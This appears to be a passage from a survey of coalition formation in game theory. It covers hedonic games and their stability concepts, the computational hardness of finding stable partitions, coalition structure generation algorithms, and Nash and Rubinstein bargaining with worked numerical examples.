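In an anonymous game, agents care only about the size of their group. Brandt and colleagues constructed an anonymous game with 15 agents and no individually stable partition; the smallest example known before had 63 agents. Preferences are single-peaked if each agent has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, an agent who wants a group of four prefers five to six and three to two. If preferences are single-peaked, moves that the receiving group accepts always end in an individually stable partition.

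Friend-and-enemy games need even less information, because each agent only sorts the others into friends and enemies. Friend-oriented agents want as many friends as possible in their group and break ties by preferring fewer enemies. Enemy-oriented agents want as few enemies as possible and break ties by preferring more friends. Both kinds of preferences are additive. With n agents, a friend-oriented agent can value each friend at n and each enemy at −1, while an enemy-oriented agent can value each friend at 1 and each enemy at −n.

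Preferences can also depend on similarity. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026), marathon runners want to train with people of similar pace, and a shortage of coaches may limit the number of groups. A runner might care about the average gap in pace to the rest of the group, the largest gap, or the share of members whose gap exceeds some limit. These measures can favor different groups. In one example, an agent with value 7 would prefer the first of two groups by average gap (1.4 against 2), but the second by largest gap (2 against 3). A stable grouping exists for each measure, whether the runners move one at a time or swap places. However, when the chosen measure is added up over all runners, the total in a stable grouping can exceed the lowest possible total by any factor.

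### Why symmetric weights lead to a Nash-stable partition

An additively separable game is symmetric if any two agents i and j place the same value, or weight, w(i, j) on each other. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric additively separable game has a Nash-stable partition. The result follows from tracking W(π), the sum of the weights of all pairs of agents in the same coalition of a partition π.

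Suppose agent i moves from coalition S to coalition T. Only the pairs that include i change. W loses i's weights with the other members of S and gains i's weights with the members of T, so

change in W = Σ w(i, j) over j in T − Σ w(i, j) over the other j in S.

This equals the change in i's own utility. Agent i moves only if its utility rises, so every move increases W. The agents can therefore never return to an earlier partition, and there are finitely many partitions, so they eventually stop. When they do, no agent can gain by moving, which is the definition of Nash stability. Theorists call a quantity like W a potential.

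In an example with three agents, w(1, 2) = 4, w(1, 3) = 1 and w(2, 3) = −3. If all three start together, agents 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 5, 1 and −2, and W is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. Agent 3 would get 0 alone, so it leaves, which raises both its utility and W by 2. In the new partition {1, 2}, {3}, agents 1 and 2 each get 4. Agent 1 would get 1 by joining agent 3, and agent 2 would get −3. Agent 3 now gets 0 and would get −2 by going back. No agent gains by moving, so the partition is Nash-stable. Its W of 4 is also the highest of the five partitions, since the others have 2, 1, 0 and −3.

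*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) extends the argument from pairs to sets of agents of any size, giving each set a weight that counts equally for all its members. For example, three musicians might be worth nothing to each other in pairs but a lot as a trio. A move by one agent still changes W by exactly that agent's gain, so a Nash-stable partition exists.

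Without symmetry, an additive game may have no stable partition. In run-and-chase, Bob values Alice at 1 and Alice values Bob at −1, so Bob wants to join Alice whenever they are apart, and Alice wants to leave whenever they are together. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives a larger example with five players at a round table. Each values the neighbour on the left at 2, the neighbour on the right at 1, and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more contains someone who would rather be alone, as does any pair who are not neighbours. A stable partition could therefore contain only neighbouring pairs and single players. If two neighbours are both alone, they will join up. Otherwise there are two pairs and one player alone. The player to the right of the lone player prefers the lone player to its current partner, and the lone player would rather have company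 from that side than stay alone. So the core is empty, and no partition is individually stable.

Adding values instead of averaging them is also essential. Brandl and colleagues give a symmetric fractional game with four agents and no Nash-stable partition. Agents 2 and 3 value each other at −5. Each of them has a mutual value of 3 with agent 4, and agent 1 has a mutual value of 1 with everyone else. In the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, agent 1 gets 1/2 and would get 2/3 with agents 3 and 4, so it joins them. Agent 4 now gets 4/3, because agent 1 has lowered its average, and leaves for agent 2, with whom it gets 3/2. Agent 1 follows agent 4 again, and agent 4 goes back to agent 3, which restores the starting partition. If preferences were additive with the same weights, agent 4 would stay with agents 1 and 3, because agent 1 would add to its utility instead of lowering its average.

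Brandl and colleagues left open whether symmetric fractional games always have an individually stable partition. Brandt and colleagues later showed that they do not.

Even in symmetric additive games, the theorem covers only moves by single agents. Sönmez and colleagues showed that additive preferences do not guarantee a core partition, even with strong extra conditions. A symmetric game with six agents illustrates why the potential argument fails for groups. The pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 have weight 6. The pairs 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1 have weight 5. The pairs 1–3, 3–5 and 5–1 have weight 4. All other pairs have weight −33, so the agents in those pairs will never share a coalition. The partition {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} is Nash-stable, but agents 3, 4 and 5 get 9, 0 and 6 in it and would get 10, 11 and 9 together, so they leave to form their own coalition.

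The leavers gain 15 in total and the agents they abandon lose 15, so W stays at 21 and no longer rules out a cycle. This game does have a cycle, since agents 5, 6 and 1 will leave next, and then agents 1, 2 and 3. The core is empty because agents 1, 3 and 5 are in the same position as the three agents in the crowd game, and each has one companion who goes along with the change.

### Building a core partition one group at a time

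A core partition must exist if the agents agree enough about which groups are good. The simplest condition of this kind is the common ranking property, due to the economists Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer. It holds if there is a single score f(S) for each coalition S such that every agent prefers the higher-scoring of any two coalitions it belongs to. Woeginger gives a short proof that a core partition then exists. The first step is to form the coalition with the highest score. None of its members can do better, so none will join a group that leaves. The next step is to remove them and do the same with the remaining agents, until nobody is left.

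Equal sharing always satisfies the condition, with f(S) = v(S)/|S|. Suppose A and B can earn 10 together, C and D can earn 6, all four can earn 18, and no other group earns more than 2 per member. The scores of these three groups are 5, 3 and 4.5, so A and B pair up first, and then C and D do. This partition is in the core, but it earns only 16 in total. If the four could negotiate shares of the 18, A and B could get 5.5 each and C and D 3.5 each, which would make everybody better off, but equal sharing rules this out. The core of a hedonic game therefore need not maximise total earnings, unlike the core of a game with transferable utility.

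Sönmez and colleagues found a weaker condition, the top coalition property, that supports the same procedure. It requires every set of agents to contain a coalition that all its members consider the best available within that set. The agents need not share one ranking of all coalitions. In the undesired guest game, the procedure forms {1, 2} first and leaves agent 3 alone. In run-and-chase, Alice forms a coalition by herself. The crowd game fails the condition because each agent's favourite partner has a different favourite.

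Enemy-oriented games have a common ranking. Each agent would rather be alone than in a group with any enemy, so only groups of mutual friends can last. Among these groups, every agent prefers larger ones. The procedure forms the largest group of mutual friends, then the largest among the remaining agents, and so on. But computing the largest such group can take far too long.

Friend-oriented games need a different argument, which Woeginger credits to Dimitrov, Borm and others. An arrow runs from each agent to each of its friends, who need not return the friendship. Two agents are placed in the same group if each can reach the other by following arrows. Suppose some agents want to leave and form a new coalition. At least one of the old groups they come from has no arrows to the others. If only part of that group leaves, one of the leavers loses a friend and gains none. If the whole group leaves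 and outsiders join it, its members have the same friends as before and more enemies. Either way, someone in the new coalition would be worse off, so the original partition is in the core.

Research teams inspired a more general version of this result. A player's preferences are top responsive if the player judges a team by the best set of collaborators in it and, when two teams have the same best set, prefers the smaller team. Aziz and Brandl credit José Alcalde and Pablo Revilla with proving that a core partition always exists when all players have such preferences. Aziz and Brandl prove that if the choice of collaborators is also mutual, there is a partition from which no set of players can move at once, to new or existing groups, so that at least one mover gains and none loses.

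### Marriage and roommates

Karakaya and Klaus point out that two famous matching problems are hedonic games in which people form groups of one or two. One is the stable marriage problem, in which each man ranks the women, each woman ranks the men, and anyone may prefer to stay single. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than with their partner, and no man and woman prefer each other to their current situations. The stable matchings are the core of a hedonic game in which everyone ranks larger groups and same-sex pairs below being alone.

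David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists. In their procedure, each man proposes to the woman he likes best. Each woman provisionally keeps the best acceptable offer she has received and rejects the rest, and each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list whom he prefers to being single. No man proposes to the same woman twice, so the process ends. If a man then prefers another woman to his partner, she has already rejected him, either because she would rather be single or because she had a better offer. She only ever replaces an offer with one she prefers, so she will not leave with him.

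An example from Aziz and Brandl shows that a core partition can exist without the top coalition property. Agents 1 and 3 are on one side of the market and agents 2 and 4 on the other. Agent 1 likes agent 2 best, agent 2 likes agent 3 best, agent 3 likes agent 4 best, and agent 4 likes agent 1 best. No two agents are each other's favourite, so there is no top coalition to form first. If agents 1 and 3 propose, they get their favourites, and the result is {1, 2}, {3, 4}. If agents 2 and 4 propose, the result is {2, 3}, {1, 4}. Both matchings are in the core. Agents 2 and 4 would like to swap partners in the first matching, but it is still in the core because everyone in a group that leaves must gain, and the swap would make agents 1 and 3 worse off.

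The roommate problem has only one side, so anyone can share with anyone. The crowd game is a roommate problem with no stable arrangement. There may also be none when four people must share two rooms. Suppose three of them have the preferences of the crowd game and all rank the fourth last. Whoever shares with the fourth person is the favourite of one of the other two and would rather live with that admirer, so they will move in together. A marriage market has no such cycle of three, because at least two of any three people are on the same side and do not want to pair up.

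### Payments, outsiders and overlapping groups

Hedonic games leave out payments between agents, effects between groups, and membership in more than one group. The justification is that this isolates the question of who belongs with whom. The crowd game has no bargaining, so its lack of a stable partition must come from the agents' preferences over company. Aziz and Savani list applications including research teams, coalition governments and wireless devices that divide up tasks, which suggests that the simplification is often useful.

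The hedonic model is less convincing where people could easily pay each other. Suppose Bob would pay up to 3 for Alice's company, and she would join him for anything over 1. If he pays her 2, both prefer being together, but the model predicts that they will stay apart. Payments can also break up groups, as in the original lunch game.

One way to bring bargaining back is to let groups divide their output by a rule and ask which rules always lead to stable groups. Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, shows that, if preferences can vary enough, the rule must align the preferences of every pair of agents. Any two agents who belong to the same two coalitions must rank those coalitions in the same order, whatever the coalitions produce. Equal sharing and Nash's solution to the bargaining problem meet this condition, but the uneven split in the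 lunch game does not. If all three players earned 11 together instead of 9, and shared it equally, player 1 would still prefer the 4.5 from a pair with player 2, but player 2 would prefer 11/3 to the 3.5 from that pair. Pycia also finds that any rule that guarantees stability works as if each agent had a bargaining function, and that agents with similar functions tend to end up together.

Effects between groups are harder to add. In the market with three firms, the profit of a firm on its own depended on whether the other two had merged, but a hedonic game would have to treat both situations as equally good for that firm. Extended models let agents rank whole partitions. Stability then depends on what a departing group expects the others to do, as in partition function games. A pessimistic group leaves only if it would gain however the others regroup, while an optimistic group leaves if it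 would gain in at least one case. Fewer partitions are stable when groups are optimistic, because they leave more readily.

People also belong to several groups at once, which a partition cannot represent. De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues describe a model that allows overlapping groups, named after Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. Agents of different types occupy points on a network, and each agent cares about who its neighbours are. Its neighbourhood serves as its coalition, and neighbourhoods can overlap. If the network consists of separate blocks whose members are all neighbours of one another, the neighbourhoods do not overlap and the model becomes a hedonic game. In a row of houses, by contrast, next-door households have different neighbourhoods, so one family's departure can please the household on its left and upset the one on its right.

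## Computational results: how hard stable groups are to find

A stable partition is of little use to agents who cannot find it, and the number of possible partitions grows very fast with the number of agents. Four agents can be partitioned in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in 51,724,158,235,372. A computer that examined a million partitions a second would need more than a year and a half to check them all for twenty agents.

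These numbers can be computed by adding one agent at a time. Suppose P(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n agents into k groups. The last agent either joins one of k groups formed by the others or stays alone while the others form k − 1 groups, so P(n, k) = k × P(n − 1, k) + P(n − 1, k − 1). Four agents can be divided into one, two, three and four groups in 1, 7, 6 and 1 ways, respectively.

### The partition with the highest total value

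When utility is transferable, only a partition with the highest total value can be stable in the sense of the core, so the agents first have to find such a partition. Computer scientists call this task coalition structure generation. The standard method, dynamic programming, works through the groups from smallest to largest. For each group, it compares what the members earn as a whole with the most they can earn if split in two, using the values already stored for smaller groups, and stores the higher number.

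Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each earn 2 alone. A and B earn 7 together, A and C earn 5, B and D earn 5, and every other pair earns 3. Any three agents earn 8 together if they include both A and B, and 6 otherwise. All four together earn 10.

| Group | Earns together | Best split | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 |
| AC, BD | 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 |
| AD, BC, CD | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
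| ABC, ABD | 8 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| ACD, BCD | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| ABCD | 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |

The value of 11 comes from splitting the four agents into {A, B} and {C, D}. The stored value of {C, D} comes from keeping C and D apart, so the best partition is {A, B}, {C}, {D}. The method never has to consider splits into three parts, because the stored values already include any further splitting.

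Each agent is in one part of a split, in the other part or outside the group, and the two parts are interchangeable, so n agents have about 3^n/2 splits. Four agents have 25 splits but only 15 partitions, so the method takes more work than listing the partitions. It takes fewer steps from eight agents onwards, and for twenty agents it takes about 1.7 billion, compared with 52 trillion partitions.

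Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, avoid much of this work by sorting partitions by the sizes of their groups. In the example, the best pair earns 7 and an agent alone earns 2, so a pair and two single agents can earn at most 11. The limit is 10 for a group of three and a single agent, and 14 for two pairs. Once the search finds a partition that earns 11, only the three partitions into two pairs could beat it, and none of them earns more than 10. With 27 agents, this method found the best partition in 0.175% of the time the fastest earlier method needed.

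*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with a form of dynamic programming that skips some group sizes. For example, the table's rows for groups of three are unnecessary, because splitting only the group of four and the pairs can produce every partition. In the worst case, the program took 1.0 seconds for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22. The number of steps can still triple with each added agent, and at that rate 40 agents would take about a century.

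If a search must stop early, it helps to know how far the best partition found could be from the optimum. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, first examine the grand coalition and every way of splitting it in two, which makes 2^(n−1) partitions. If no coalition has a negative value, the best of these partitions is worth at least 1/n of the optimum. This is because every coalition appears in one of them, so the best is worth at least as much as the most valuable coalition, and the optimal partition contains at most n coalitions. Examining one more partition, with every agent alone, improves the guarantee to 2/n.

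For twenty agents, the search covers only about one partition in a hundred million, but it guarantees only a tenth of the optimum. Sandholm and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee anything after examining fewer than 2^(n−1) partitions, because a coalition missing from those partitions could be worth any amount. Results are usually much better than the guarantee. In the four-agent example, the best of the first eight partitions is worth 10, and the optimum is 11.

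Agents who share the search may also cheat, by searching less than they should or by hiding a partition that would give them a lower payoff. Sandholm and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen agent should repeat another agent's search and collect a fine if it finds a better partition than the other reported. In equilibrium the agents randomise, and a large enough fine makes honest searching almost certain and checks rare. The agents need a binding agreement because somebody has to enforce the fine.

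### Deciding whether a stable partition exists

A hedonic game may have no stable partition, so the basic computational problem is to decide whether one exists. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if there is a fast way to check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if one can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for them all, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

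The length of the input depends on how the agents describe their preferences. If every agent ranks every coalition, the input is so long that trying every partition takes only slightly more than polynomial time in the input's length, so Woeginger thinks this version is unlikely to be NP-complete. In 2004, Coralio Ballester studied a shorter description, in which each agent lists only the coalitions it likes at least as much as being alone. He proved that, with this description, deciding whether a core, Nash-stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-complete.

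Woeginger gives a short hardness proof for the core. It starts from a known NP-complete problem, which asks whether everyone in a set of people can be divided into teams of three chosen from a permitted list. The proof turns this into a hedonic game by giving each person x two companions, x′ and x″, and specifying which groups each agent accepts and how the agent ranks them.

| Agent | Best | Next | Then | Last |
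|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | any permitted team with x in it | with x″ | with x′ | alone |
| x′ | with x | with x″ | alone | |
| x″ | with x′ | with x | alone | |

If x is not in a permitted team, x and its two companions are in the same position as the three agents in the crowd game, so no arrangement of them is stable. If every person is in a permitted team, each pair of companions can form a stable group. Companion x′ would rather be with x, but x has no reason to leave the team. So the game has a core partition exactly when the permitted teams can cover everyone without overlapping.

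If six people can form the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, choosing {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} covers everyone exactly once, so the game with all eighteen agents has a core partition. If {1, 5, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, every two teams overlap and there is no core partition. With many people, no known method for choosing teams that cover everyone without overlapping always avoids searching through a huge number of combinations.

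Additively separable games have a much shorter description, since each agent just gives a value for every other agent. For the core this makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed partition means looking for a group that would leave, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups. Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete. The full problem is to decide whether there is a partition that every possible group would decline to leave. Problems with this "there is ... such that for every ..." form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Woeginger proved in 2013 that the core problem is among the hardest at this level, so even a computer that could answer any NP question in one step would probably not solve it quickly.

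Woeginger's survey left open whether the same is true of the strict core, where a group leaves if at least one member gains and none loses. Dominik Peters proved in 2017 that it is, and that both results hold even when any two agents value each other equally.

Checking whether a partition is stable is easier when only single agents move, since each agent has at most n groups to consider. Deciding whether an additive game has a Nash stable or individually stable partition is therefore in NP, and both problems are NP-complete. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe show in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that the Nash stability problem remains NP-complete even if agents value each friend at 1 and each enemy at −1.

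The core rests on the assumption that a group will leave whenever all its members would gain. If the agents cannot find such a group, a partition outside the core may last a long time.

### Stable partitions that take too long to reach

In a symmetric additively separable game, agents who keep moving to groups they prefer always end in a Nash-stable partition, because every such move raises W, the sum of the weights within groups. But this may take exponentially many moves. Since a Nash-stable partition always exists, NP-completeness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one.

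The class PLS (polynomial local search) describes this situation. In a PLS problem, the task is to find a solution with no better neighbouring solution, and a better neighbour can be found quickly whenever one exists. Each step is therefore fast, but the search may take an extremely large number of steps. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem, even one that didn't use local search, would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Researchers doubt that such a method exists, although PLS problems are probably easier than NP-complete ones.

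In *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, Gairing and Savani (2015) worked out how the difficulty of finding a stable grouping depends on who can block a player's move between groups.

| Who can block a move | Finding a stable partition |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash stability) | PLS-complete |
| Any member of the new group who dislikes the mover (individual stability) | PLS-complete |
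| A vote in the new group | PLS-complete |
| Any member of the old group who likes the mover | Fast |
| Any such member of either group (contractual individual stability) | Fast |
| A majority in either group | Fast |
| A vote in the old group only | Left open |

The proof for Nash stability starts from a PLS-complete game in which everyone must join one of two parties. It adds two players who detest each other but whom every other player values enormously. Every stable partition then has exactly two groups, one around each added player, and corresponds to a stable division of the original players between the two parties. Without the added players, a game with only negative weights would be trivial, because everyone would stay alone.

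Letting members of the group an agent is leaving block the move makes finding stable groups easy, because it limits how often agents move. If an agent joins a group containing someone with whom it has a positive weight, each of the two can block the other's departure, so neither will ever move again. If agents always make their best available move, each moves at most twice, first to be alone and then to join a group.

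Under individual stability, members can block an agent from joining their group but not from leaving it. This rules out more moves than Nash stability does, but a stable outcome is still hard to reach because agents can later leave the groups that welcomed them.

### What happens when agents simply move

Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe point out that a fast algorithm may not help much in practice, because using it requires a central authority that can collect everyone's preferences, compute a partition and enforce it. Without such an authority, agents would probably move whenever they could gain.

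If no stable partition exists, these moves can never end. They can also cycle when one does exist. For marathon runners who want the smallest average gap in pace and are content alone, de la Haye and Soheil report that Milchtaich and Winter gave a fast way to compute a stable grouping, but also found a cycle of improving moves with only two groups. A coach could therefore find a stable grouping that the runners might never reach by themselves.

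Zech and Bullinger study how hard it is to predict the outcome from a given starting partition. They prove that it is computationally hard to decide whether some order of moves ends in a stable partition, and also whether every order does. Both results hold in additively separable and fractional games, for nearly every reasonable rule about whose consent a mover needs. Their proof uses a small game without a stable partition as a building block, so finding one suitable example is enough to prove hardness for a new rule.

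When a move needs the consent of everyone it affects, the process must stop eventually, but it may take a long time. Zech and Bullinger show that in additive games where all the agents start alone, some sequence of moves finishes in a number of steps proportional to the number of agents. They do not know how to find that sequence efficiently in general, and a bad sequence can take exponentially many steps. Gairing and Savani's fast result for the same kind of consent is consistent with this because it requires symmetric weights.

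Consent from the new group alone can be enough if preferences are simple. Suppose agents value each other at 1 or −1, not necessarily mutually, and can join a group only if every member values them at 1. When an agent leaves a group of s members for one that then has t members, the mover gains at least 1, the other members of the new group gain t − 1 in total, and the remaining members of the old group lose at most s − 1 in total. Welfare therefore changes by at least 1 + t − s, which can be negative, so welfare does not have to rise with every move.

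Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe solve this problem with a counting argument. The difference t − s is also the change in the number of pairs of agents who share a group. That number always lies between 0 and n(n − 1)/2, so the differences over any sequence of moves add up to at least −n(n − 1)/2. Welfare therefore rises by at least k − n(n − 1)/2 over k moves. Since welfare always lies between −n(n − 1) and n(n − 1), it can rise by at most 2n(n − 1). So k is at most 5n(n − 1)/2, and ten agents must stop after at most 225 moves. Without the consent rule, deciding whether the same kind of game has any stable partition is NP-complete.

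A different quantity works for games in which agents care about the mix of types in their group. In the bakers and millers game, each baker wants as many millers per baker as possible at its location, and each miller wants the reverse. Suppose one town has 5 bakers and 7 millers and another has 3 of each. A baker in the second town will move to the first, because that raises its number of millers per baker from 1 to 7/6.

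Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, count the ways to line up the people in each town, treating people with the same trade as interchangeable, and multiply the counts. The baker's move raises this product from 792 × 20 = 15,840 to 1,716 × 10 = 17,160. They prove that every improving move raises the product, and that the number of moves before the process stops grows no faster than n³ for a fixed number of types. Earlier work had left open whether such a quantity existed for this game, and whether a stable outcome always exists when both bakers and millers can use only certain locations. The new proof, about a page long, shows that the answer to both questions is yes.

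Engineers can also design agents so that their moves stop quickly. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2018) let robots choose among tasks, where each robot prefers fewer companions on any given task. Suppose the robots join one at a time, and each chooses its best task. A newcomer may make a task too crowded for a robot already there, which then moves to its own best task and may displace another robot. Only one task at a time has one more robot than it had before the newcomer arrived. A robot that moves has already accepted its new task with the extra robot there, so it will not move again until the next newcomer arrives. The arrival of the nth robot therefore causes at most n moves, including its own choice, and 100 robots need at most 5,050 moves in total.

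The robots have no central controller and communicate only with their neighbours, so news of a move may have to cross up to d links, where d is the diameter of the communication network. The algorithm reaches a Nash-stable partition in a number of iterations that grows at most in proportion to n²d. This bound depends on the robots' dislike of crowding, so it does not cover tasks for which a robot wants more partners, such as lifting a heavy object.

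### Small, structured and random groups

Hardness results describe how the worst-case work grows with the number of agents, so they have little bearing on games with few agents. With ten agents, a computer can determine whether the core is empty, however complicated the preferences are, by testing every partition against all 1,023 coalitions. This requires about 119 million checks, which take very little time.

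The PLS results also depend on very precise weights. Suppose twenty agents have symmetric integer weights from −10 to 10. There are 190 pairs, so W lies between −1,900 and 1,900. Each move raises W by at least 1, so the agents stop after at most 3,800 moves. An exponentially long sequence of moves needs weights with many digits, and people's feelings about their colleagues are unlikely to be that precise.

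Limiting which groups can form may make good partitions much easier to find. Vinyals, Voice and colleagues (2013), in *A Hierarchical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, consider agents on a network who can work together only if they are connected. For some networks, their method finds the partition with the highest total value in minutes, where earlier methods took hours. But stable partitions can be hard to find even on a simple network. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) considers symmetric additive games on a star, where one central agent is linked to each of the others. Only the central agent's group can have more than one member, yet finding a Nash-stable partition is still PLS-complete.

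The difficulty also depends on how agents' preferences are structured. An algorithm can find a core partition quickly in friend-oriented games, but doing so is NP-hard in enemy-oriented games. Researchers are still studying such differences. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025), for example, deals with agents who also care about how satisfied others are with their groups.

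Bullinger and Kraiczy argue that many of the games used to prove hardness look unrealistic and delicately constructed, and note that researchers found some only by computer search. Their own algorithm is fast and almost always finds an individually stable partition in large random games. It divides the agents into 20 batches and, within each batch, forms small cliques whose members all value each other at 1/2 or more on a scale from −1 to 1. About one pair in sixteen meets this condition. These cliques keep their members happy but are too small to guarantee that at least one member objects to each outsider. The algorithm therefore merges one clique from each batch into a larger group, then adds the agents left over.

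However, this guarantee applies only in the limit of very large numbers of agents. Even with a million agents, the cliques would have only two or three members each, so the guarantee doesn't cover a department of fifty people.

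## Theorems on agreements that must enforce themselves

The results so far assume that the members of a coalition that breaks away will do what they agreed. If nothing enforces an agreement, a theory has to explain why the players would keep it and how they chose it over others. Ray and Vohra call these the problems of enforcement and formation, and most models solve one by assuming that the other does not arise.

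### Bargaining between two players

The Nash program models negotiations as moves in a non-cooperative game. In 1953 Nash applied it to two players, using a solution he had published in 1950. If the players get payoffs d₁ and d₂ when they fail to agree, and u₁ and u₂ when they agree, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Nash proved that only this rule meets four requirements. It leaves no way to make one player better off without making the other worse off, it treats players in identical positions identically, it does not depend on the units used to measure each player's payoff, and its choice stays the same if options it did not choose are removed.

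For example, two people must divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both value money in proportion to the amount and the first person gets x, the product of their utilities is x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets 50. If the second person instead dislikes risk and values a sum of money at its square root, the product is x√(100 − x). This is largest when the first person gets 66.7, where it is 385, compared with 354 at an equal split and 358 when the first person gets 80. The cautious person therefore gets only a third.

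In Nash's 1953 game, two players name their demands at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. If they are dividing 100, every split that uses all of it is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who faces a demand for 70 can do no better than ask for 30. Nash narrowed this down by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let h be the probability that demands worth u₁ and u₂ are compatible. The first player wants to maximise u₁h. Because the first player cannot change u₂, this is the same as maximising u₁u₂h, and the second player maximises the same product for the same reason. The demands that maximise it are therefore an equilibrium, and they approach the Nash bargaining solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

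In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a cake worth 1. The game ends when the responder accepts a proposal. Each rejection delays the game by one round, which multiplies the value of any later payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

Ray points out that any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, since both players could insist on it forever. But a player who expects 0.6 in the next round should accept anything above 0.6δ now, so a threat to refuse such an offer is not credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring every threat and promise to be worth carrying out at every later point.

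This requirement leaves only one division. Let M and m be the most and the least that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The responder will accept anything above δM, because refusing could not bring more, so m ≥ 1 − δM. The responder can also get at least δm by refusing, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Together these give m = M = 1/(1 + δ). The responder accepts the first offer, and with δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. If the players have different discount factors, a player's share rises with their patience. A first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.714 against a responder with 0.8.

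Rubinstein's model also reproduces the unequal split with the cautious player. Suppose the first player keeps x when proposing and gets y when the other proposes. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept, so y = δx and √(100 − x) = δ√(100 − y). Solving gives x = 100(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²), which is 70.1 for δ = 0.9, 67.0 for δ = 0.99, and approaches Nash's 66.7 as δ approaches 1.

The Nash solution and alternating offers can give different answers when a player has an outside option. Suppose two patient players whose utility is linear in money divide a cake worth 1, and the first could walk away with 0.3. If 0.3 is the first player's disagreement payoff, the Nash solution gives that player 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. Under the alternating-offers model in Ray (2007), *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, the first player would get only 0.5, because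 a threat to leave a deal worth 0.5 for an option worth 0.3 is not credible. A threat to take an option worth 0.6 would be credible, and the first player would then get exactly 0.6.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, use both ideas for larger groups. Like Nash, they subtract each individual's disagreement payoff and maximize the product of the gains, but they treat the threats of coalitions only as limits on the outcome. Suppose A, B and C can earn 1 together, A and B can earn 0.8 without C, and no other smaller coalition can earn anything. A and B must then get at least 0.8 between them, so the product is largest when they get 0.4 each and C gets 0.2. If A and B could earn only 0.6 without C, their threat would make no difference, because an equal split already gives them about 0.67 together.

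### When several players change plans together

Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, strong Nash equilibrium, under which no group of any size can change its strategies so that all its members gain while the other players' strategies stay the same.

The prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because the pair would gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Without enforcement, however, this is a weak objection to mutual defection, since each prisoner would then gain by defecting again. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed that only self-enforcing joint changes should count against an equilibrium. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group has a profitable joint change of plan that would survive further changes by its own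 members, where those further changes must pass the same test. Mutual defection is therefore coalition-proof.

With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. In the stag hunt, both players choosing the safe action is not coalition-proof, because both would gain by switching to the risky action together, and neither would then want to switch back. Both choosing the risky action is coalition-proof, because it is a Nash equilibrium and no other is better for both.

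With three players, even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each agent in the crowd game names one partner or nobody, and two agents pair up if they name each other. If agents 1 and 2 are together, agents 2 and 3 can both gain by naming each other. Neither can then gain from a further change within the new pair, so their plan counts as self-enforcing. The same argument rules out every other pair, and if all three are alone, any two will pair up. The definition arguably counts too many plans as self-enforcing. Agent 3 would soon leave agent 2 for agent 1, but this is not considered because agent 1 was not part of the group that changed its plan.

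### Promises backed by future play

Repetition can make cooperation self-enforcing even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the players never know that a round is the last. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Cooperating earns 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore self-enforcing if

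2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, so even players who don't mind waiting need at least a 50% chance of meeting again.

The folk theorem generalises this result. Take any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, and suppose each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. If δ is close enough to 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those averages. (With three or more players, the theorem also needs a mild condition that makes it possible to punish one player without punishing everyone equally.)

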